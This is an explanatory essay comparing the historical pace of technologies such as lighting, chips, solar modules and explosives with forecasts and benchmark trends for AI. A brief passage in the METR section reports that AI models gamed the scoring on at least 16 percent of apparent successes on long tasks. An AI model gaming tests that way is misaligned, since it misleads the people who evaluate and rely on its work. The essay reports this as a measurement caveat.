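# The historical pace of technological progress and claims about AI breakthroughs

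## What is claimed for AI, and what "pace" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people do by thinking, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Most of today's systems are models, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values that a computer tunes using a large set of examples. Engineers call the amount of calculation used to train or run a model its *compute*. The best-known models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Gemini, which Google makes through its laboratory Google DeepMind.

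Some people expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, others within several decades, and both appeal to the history of technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) sets out two readings of that history. In the first, AI is another *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that most of the economy comes to use and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and in each case laws, firms and schools had time to adapt. In the second, AI is a break with the past, because AI systems may improve themselves in a feedback loop that moves too fast for laws, firms and schools to keep up.

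Makrehchi takes a position in between and proposes some signs to watch. One is whether compute, energy and data stay scarce, since they limit AI as long as they do. Any of them could then be a *bottleneck*, the slowest necessary input, which sets the pace of the whole however fast the others grow. If a car plant has enough engines for 1,000 cars a month but enough tyres for only 300, it ships 300 cars, and adding a second engine line doesn't increase that number.

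### The forecasts

Most forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually defined as an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions vary by author, and the predicted dates vary with them, so it matters exactly what each person expects.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean the full range. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, so roughly 2028 or 2029. He has also proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years, but news outlets disagree about the older figures, so the shortening is less certain than the current estimate.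 *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, reports that in April Hassabis named compute as the biggest bottleneck, and that two months later he predicted ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a scale that starts lower. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories or symphonies. Legg's test for minimal AGI is still strict. The system has to pass every typical human task, and then teams with full access to its workings have to search for weak points for months and find none. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*,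 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. The two founders therefore disagree more than the headlines suggest, because a machine that could derive general relativity would count as full AGI on Legg's scale, which the interview would put at about 2031 to 2034.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed position on 13 November 2026. Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel bases the argument on progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers; by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem,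 one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which models excel, because a laboratory can test by experiment whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and has little need of a theory that explains the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel grants the point but replies that the Millennium problem was solved without any of that. This is a good reply about mathematics, but it carries over to AI research only if most of that research also consists of well-scoped problems with checkable answers. Patel also does not think that current models are ready to take over office jobs. A follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*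 (2026), repeats Patel's long-held view that the models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait and gives even odds of full automation by 2040. Erdil gave this estimate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They differ most over a *software-only singularity*, a feedback loop in which better AI uses a fixed stock of chips more efficiently to do AI research, which yields still better AI, until ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that such a loop produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and thinks the evidence for the loop does not support a higher figure. Kokotajlo gives over 50 percent, and expects present weaknesses, such as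 needing far more data than a human to learn, to disappear once the loop is running.

Erdil expects considerable near-term progress, predicting that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 and Erdil's date of 2040 refer to different events, so they need not conflict. The choice of event can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second date is 69 years later because full automation requires putting the machines to work as well as building them. These forecasts are old, and the same report finds that rewording a question can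 move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Erdil and Patel do disagree, since Patel expects by 2030 something close to what Erdil thinks unlikely before 2029.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

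Nobody has yet digested the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that no human-readable paper exists and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof took months of expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

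AI is doing less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, gave models tasks its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65 percent in October. Newer models appeared within weeks, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

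Whether this already counts as AGI depends partly on which definition one prefers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. Mollick calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI by that standard. It is expert at many things but well behind people at others, and its weaknesses no longer appear as simple errors.

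### Four meanings of pace

People who say that AI is moving fast, or slowly, may have any of four quantities in mind.

*Improvement in performance* is how quickly a technique gets better, such as a lamp giving more light per watt, a chip doing more calculations per second, or a system scoring higher on a test. The *rate of new inventions* is how often someone produces the first working form of a new technique. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technique among the people and firms that could use it, and the natural way to measure it is by the percentage who do. The *effect on output per worker* is how much more each worker produces because the technique exists. Living standards depend on output per worker in the long run, so this is usually what people mean when they talk about transforming an economy.

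Electricity advanced quickly by some of these measures and slowly by others. Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882. Inventions followed quickly, and by the end of the decade engineers had practical transformers, an alternating-current motor and electric streetcars. Performance also improved. A tungsten lamp of 1920 gave several times as much light per watt as Edison's early carbon filaments. Diffusion was slower. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. Growth in output per factory worker jumped in the 1920s, some forty years after the power station opened.

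Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, split off from DeepMind in 2021 to turn AI advances in biology into medicines. According to 澎湃新闻, the company reported in February 2026 that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, a leading DeepMind system, on the hardest problems of how drug molecules bind to proteins. But in October it was still preparing its first application to test a drug in humans, so no patients had yet benefited from an approved Isomorphic drug.

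AI models keep reaching the top of new benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, while the economic impact of AI seems to grow more slowly. Slow diffusion may explain some of this gap, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects diffusion to take decades. Hong and colleagues also point to the benchmarks themselves, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train their models to pass. Part of the gap may therefore come from scores that overstate what the models can do.

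The same distinctions apply to the forecasts. Hassabis and Legg predict performance. Patel predicts performance and, through automated research, a much higher rate of invention. Erdil's full automation requires diffusion as well as both of these, if it means that machines actually do the work.

### Growth rates, doubling times and S-curves

Suppose that a quantity starts at $x_0$ and grows by the same fraction $r$ every year. After $t$ years it has reached

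$$x(t) = x_0(1+r)^t.$$

The doubling time $T$ is the value of $t$ at which the quantity reaches $2x_0$. Setting $(1+r)^T = 2$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+r)}.$$

At 2 percent a year, $r = 0.02$ and $T = 0.693/0.0198$, or 35 years. At 100 percent a year, $r = 1$ and $T$ is one year. Over 35 years, a quantity growing at 2 percent a year doubles once, while one growing at 100 percent a year doubles 35 times, which multiplies it by about 34 billion.

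The formula also makes Hassabis's "century of change in a decade" easier to picture. If the change is growth in output per person at 2 percent a year, roughly the long-run American rate, a century of it multiplies output per person by 7.2. Fitting that into ten years requires growth of 22 percent a year, which doubles output per person every three and a half years. By comparison, China's economy grew at about 10 percent a year during the three decades of its boom.

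All this assumes that $r$ is constant, but some people claim that AI is changing it. Patel reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's rate of progress on well-scoped tasks was twice what it had been a year earlier, with most of the acceleration probably due to its use of AI in research. For comparison, if an economy's growth rate rose from 2 to 4 percent, its doubling time would fall from 35 years to about 18.

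Growth can also slow down. An *S-curve* starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit. The standard example is the logistic curve,

$$x(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $L$ is the limit, $k$ sets the steepness and $t_0$ is the moment at which the quantity reaches half of $L$. Long before $t_0$ the exponential term in the denominator dwarfs the 1, and the curve is then almost exactly $Le^{k(t-t_0)}$, which is growth at a steady percentage rate. Early data therefore cannot tell anyone whether a limit is coming, or where it lies.

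Diffusion has a known limit. If 1 percent of firms use a technique and the share doubles every year, it reaches 64 percent after six years and cannot double again. Performance has no such obvious ceiling. In Erdil's account of the software-only singularity, the loop runs for many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it fizzles out. A forecaster has to judge how far the curve's limit $L$ lies above the present level, and the steepness of the line so far doesn't help with that.

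## How fast technologies have improved

Most technologies improve slowly compared with microchips. Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy and materials, argues this in *Moore's Curse*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, using measurements that go back as far as 1881. He complains that fast progress in electronics has led people to expect the same from cars, medicine and energy. The table lists the rates in the essay and adds each quantity's doubling time.

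| What improved | Period | Percent a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5 | 46 |
| Energy needed per ton of steel | 1950–2010 | 1.7 (falling) | 41 to halve |
| American corn yields | since 1950 | 2 | 35 |
| Fuel efficiency of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5 | 28 |
| Indoor light per watt | 1881–2014 | 2.6 | 27 |
| Outdoor light per watt | 1881–2014 | 3.1 | 22 |
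| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Components on a microchip | after 1975 | 46 | 1.5 |

Apart from travel and chips, every technology here improves by about 1.5 to 3 percent a year. Indoor lamps improved by 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014. By the end of that period they gave about 32 times as much light per watt, while chips make a 32-fold gain in seven and a half years.

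The 46 percent can mislead. Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had doubled in a year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and Smil uses the 18 months at which the trend later settled. Something that doubles in 18 months grows in one year by a factor of $2^{1/1.5} = 1.59$, or 59 percent. Smil's figure is the *continuous* rate, the $g$ in

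$$x(t) = x_0e^{gt},$$

which treats growth as happening at every instant instead of once a year. Setting $e^{1.5g} = 2$ gives $g = 0.693/1.5 = 0.46$. Both numbers describe the same chips. For slow growth the difference is tiny, since 2.6 percent continuous is 2.63 percent compounded annually. The doubling time is $0.693/g$, which gives 27 years for indoor lighting, 35 for corn and 46 for turbogenerators.

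The same confusion arises with a later figure of Smil's, quoted in the newsletter essay *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* Smil says that microchip capacity has grown about 35 percent a year since 1970, and that chips in 2020 had more than 10 million times as many components as the first microprocessor of 1971. Compounding 35 percent once a year for 49 years gives an increase of only 2.4 million times. A continuous rate of 35 percent gives 28 million times, so Smil must mean a continuous rate. At that rate, capacity doubles every two years, as Moore expected in 1975.

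A rate of improvement also depends on the start and end dates. Ocean liners travelled at about 35 kilometres an hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 in 1958. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. From 1900 to 2014, the speed of travel rose by a little under 3 percent a year, similar to the other rates in the table, even though it hardly rose in the second half of that period.

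Smil chose examples to make a point, and a broader sample looks less gloomy. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies, of which 53 had become significantly cheaper. The median rate of decline among the 53 was about 7 percent a year. Expressed as continuous annual rates, costs fell 10 percent for solar modules, 12 percent for polyester fibre, 50 percent for transistors and 84 percent for DNA sequencing. DNA sequencing therefore improved faster than chips, a clear exception to Smil's rule that progress outside electronics is ten times slower.

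The results differ partly because Smil mostly measures physical efficiency, while Farmer and Lafond measure cost. A bigger factory can make a plastic cheaper without anyone improving the plastic. The sample also somewhat overstates progress. Farmer and Lafond took whatever records they could find, and their chemical prices come from a 1972 book, so those prices end before the oil shocks. I would not treat 7 percent as typical of technology in general.

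### How far to trust a trend

Moore's law is an observed trend that engineers sustained by shrinking transistors and doing ever more research. People forecast by extending such trends, so it matters how quickly those forecasts become inaccurate.

Farmer and Lafond first compare three ways of producing electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the 1950s. Nuclear electricity has since become two or three times more expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A sceptic could fairly ask why coal shouldn't now become cheap and solar expensive.

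To answer this, they model cost as a *random walk with drift*. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The usual alternative is to draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat each year's departure from it as temporary. In a random walk the shocks stay. If a shortage makes panels 20 percent dearer this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

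The forecast is simple. Take the average yearly change over the last $m$ years and assume it will continue for another $\tau$ years. Let $z$ be the error in the forecast logarithm, divided by the estimate of $K$ from the same $m$ years. The expected value of $z^2$ is

$$\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) \times \frac{m-1}{m-3}.$$

The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast is. The last fraction corrects for estimating $K$ from limited data.

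The cost of transistors fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with $K = 0.24$, so the ten-year forecast is a cost $e^5$, or 148, times lower. With 37 yearly changes in the record, the typical error is a factor of 2.4, so a cost between 60 and 360 times lower would be unsurprising. With only five yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of 6.4, and the range runs from about 23 to 950. Either record is enough to forecast correctly that transistors will get much cheaper, but a short record, like AI's, leaves the amount very uncertain.

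Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting. Starting from a past date, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast every later year in the record, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. After rescaling, the errors for very different technologies followed much the same distribution, provided the model allowed a shock in one year to be related to the next. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. For solar modules, they estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. By the mid-2020s, modules cost well under half the 2013 price.

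The test excluded 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time would not have had those full records. The test therefore supports extending the trend of a technology that is known to be improving, but it is less useful for a new technology that could turn out like either solar or nuclear power.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across the sample, $K$ is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, or about 0.04 at 2 percent a year and 0.40 at 50 percent. They guess that this reflects a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster progress amplifies fluctuations. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that extrapolating from cumulative production instead of time, a rule known as Wright's law, does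 only slightly better.

### Which curve to fit

All this assumes that the drift stays the same. People have argued for more than a century about whether technological progress as a whole speeds up, continues at a steady percentage rate or levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the claim that it speeds up to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams used the doubling rate of coal output to propose a "Law of Acceleration" for technological change. He later extended the law to thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

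Steady percentage growth never does this. It gives enormous numbers but no date at which they become infinite. For that, the percentage rate has to rise as the quantity rises. If the rate is proportional to $x$ itself, so that $dx/dt = ax^2$, the solution is

$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - ax_0t},$$

and the denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(ax_0)$. A forecaster who picks this curve will always get a date for infinity out of it, whatever the data. Coal itself did not even keep up steady growth. In the late nineteenth century world output was doubling about every 15 years. At that pace it would have grown more than 300-fold between 1900 and 2025, and it actually grew roughly tenfold.

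In a more careful version of this argument, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technique follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but argues that another then takes over and builds on it. He calls the result "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which together form an exponential curve. Using this "Law of Accelerating Returns", he predicts that the Singularity, by which he means the merging of human and artificial intelligence, will happen in the mid-2040s.

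Smil's examples partly fit this pattern. In lighting, tungsten filaments replaced carbon ones, and fluorescent tubes and then light-emitting diodes followed. This cascade of S-curves produced an improvement of 2.6 percent a year over 133 years. In travel, jets replaced liners and propeller aircraft, but nothing faster has lasted since. Concorde was faster, but airlines retired it in 2003. So successors often arrive, but they need not arrive on time or improve faster than their predecessors. Kurzweil can reply that the law is about technology as a whole, so a stalled branch doesn't refute it. But that requires a measure of technology as a whole, and I don't know of one that people on both sides would accept.

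Kurzweil's most persistent critic is Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in his book. Modis thinks anything subject to competition meets natural limits, so he sees Kurzweil's exponential as the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil answers that they only disagree about how long progress will take to level off. That is a large disagreement, but data from the early part of the curve can't settle it.

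In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini compare this with the current American rate of about 92 percent, which is still rising. Modis had presented his number as notional, so it was not fully a failed prediction. Still, internet use is about the easiest case for an S-curve, because the share of people online cannot exceed 100 percent. Since a fit made halfway up the curve can miss the ceiling by 20 points even in this case, a fit to a quantity with no known ceiling deserves very little confidence.

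### AI measured in hours

METR, the evaluation organisation that studied Anthropic's rate of progress, has the best-known trend line for AI. It expresses a model's ability as a length of time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent (a model with tools, working through many steps) try each task six times. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to it, which one can write as

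$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, and METR calls $h$ the 50 percent *time horizon*. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take people around 50 minutes. This task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth has since sped up. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, as of October 2026 METR's fit to models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. That is roughly a sevenfold increase a year, with an interval of about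 fivefold to elevenfold.

METR fits an exponential because it matched the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, which is the same problem Modis had. An exponential seems right for describing the past, but it gives no reason to think that a ceiling is far away.

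The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong writer, reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon $h$ shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time too. This could happen if METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

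Changing the tasks can also change the estimated trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Few of the original tasks are still hard enough to test the newest models, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A METR note of March 2026 reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate because the model had gamed the scoring.

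A forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR illustrates both how fast AI has improved and how imprecise the measurements are. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the earlier forecast much too conservative. The 95 percent interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been barely better than its predecessor or already well past the forecast for the end of the year.

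Doublings of AI time horizons do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons came from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, so even if the doubling time stays constant, each doubling on today's longer tasks represents more progress than a doubling did then.

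In November 2026 METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on work that requires judgement. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff rated as clearly useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but much less well where nobody can check the answer quickly.

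The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this matters a great deal outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work, using the stricter standard of 80 percent success. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing each company's figure with the estimated horizon of the same model reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

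Those gaps are still huge, but the two sides measure different things. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and someone who knows the code may need far less time. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. I think Naam is right that nobody should read a 20-hour horizon as 20 hours of a colleague's work. His claim that real-world progress is also much slower is more important but less well supported, because it relies on OpenAI's figures from June to October, and staff may well have been handing over harder work as the models improved.

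### AI measured in points and prices

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks so that it does not depend on one set of tasks, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and a model's expected score rises along an S-curve as $C - D$ increases. Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce all the scores. A benchmark that every model has mastered is no longer informative, but harder ones can replace it on the same scale.

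METR used a version of this index when it concluded that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared the months since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) In a forum comment, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) replotted METR's chart in several ways and put the new pace at about 29 points a year. One alternative fits about as well, in which progress jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and the slope became 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump plus a milder acceleration would make next year's progress slower than a simple doubling suggests.

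Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

The index also leaves out anything that benchmarks don't measure. Hong found that six models fell short of the standard for an Epoch employee, including the two that lead the index.

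The index's unit and zero point are arbitrary. We can say that a model gained twice as many points this year as last, but not that it is twice as capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The index therefore has no doubling time to compare with Smil's.

The closest thing AI has to Farmer and Lafond's data is the falling price of a given level of performance, though the best-known figures are now two years old. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. It halved about every three months, several times faster than the average rate for DNA sequencing.

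Some of that fall may come from small models that developers trained to do well on such exams. The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a job takes, and newer models often generate long reasoning before answering. A lower price for performance that earlier models had already reached helps the technology spread, but it doesn't show how quickly the best models are improving.

### Why lumens per watt is a hard comparison

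These numbers are hard to compare with those in Smil's table. A doubling every 129 days is a continuous rate of 196 percent a year, about 75 times the rate for indoor lighting. But a lumen was the same amount of light in 1881 as in 2014, and a watt can produce at most 683 lumens, in pure green light. Task-hours depend on which tasks and people METR picks, and they have no known maximum. Farmer and Lafond had a mild form of this problem with television sets, which changed so much in quality that the cost of "a television" hardly described one product.

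Lumens per watt also measures output relative to input, which METR's time horizon does not. Developers have been using far more compute for each generation of models, so part of the horizon's rise comes from more compute rather than better methods. The equivalent in lighting would be the brightest lamp built each year, however much electricity it used. That record could rise very quickly while ordinary lamps improved by 2.6 percent a year. The price of GPT-3.5-level answers is a fairer comparison in this respect, and it has also fallen much faster than lighting improved, so accounting for inputs probably would not make AI progress look slow.

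The lighting series covers 133 years, while METR's covers about seven. Someone who measured aircraft speeds for only a few years up to 1958 would have captured the change from propellers to jets, and could have drawn a very steep trend line.

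## Sudden jumps in the historical record

Extending a trend line assumes that nothing abrupt will happen. People who expect AI to change the world suddenly can object that the most important advances are the ones that depart from the trend. A *discontinuity* is an advance of this kind, a single step equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent about five years looking for discontinuities in history. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports what the group found in 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

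### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a record stood at $x_0$ when someone last broke it, $\Delta t$ years ago, and had been rising by $r$ units a year. If a new device takes the record to $x_1$, the size of the jump in years is

$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - \Delta t.$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record of 600 units that has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. Those 200 units would normally take 100 years, so the device came 95 years early. If the record had been growing at a steady percentage rate instead, the expected time would be $\ln(x_1/x_0)/g$ years, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the old and new records and $g$ is the continuous growth rate. Both calculations subtract the time since the previous record, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's progress all at once does not count as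 a jump.

The arithmetic alone gives some silly results. In AI Impacts' table of Atlantic crossings, Columbus's second voyage counts as 1,465 years of progress because it was much faster than his first. So a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did *robust*.

Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but those trends were too short, sparse or erratic for this to be surprising. These are the ten large ones:

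| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
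| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon's crossing | about 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends contain at least one of these large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) treats this figure as a loose upper bound for technology generally, because the researchers were looking for jumps and offered a bounty for good suggestions. Grace also considers much of the data somewhat unreliable and expects that more checking would change many details, though she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

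### A bomb, an aeroplane and a ship

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, from gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the 1940s, this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. On these rounded numbers, the figure had been doubling every 500 years, so the rise from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years, at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gives about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 on other readings of the trend.

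Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, so engineers could not start with a weak version and improve it. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still about 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

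The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic has a different explanation. In 1913 the *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 to anyone who could fly across the ocean within 72 hours, but the First World War interrupted the contest. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland, covering about 3,040 kilometres in 16 hours 27 minutes, according to Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought* (2017). They averaged about 185 kilometres an hour, nearly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

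Aircraft had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could fly at about 48 kilometres an hour, roughly the record liners reached in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. Aircraft speed and range improved over the next 16 years, but the ocean-crossing record did not change until an aircraft could fly far enough, when it reflected all the accumulated gains in speed at once.

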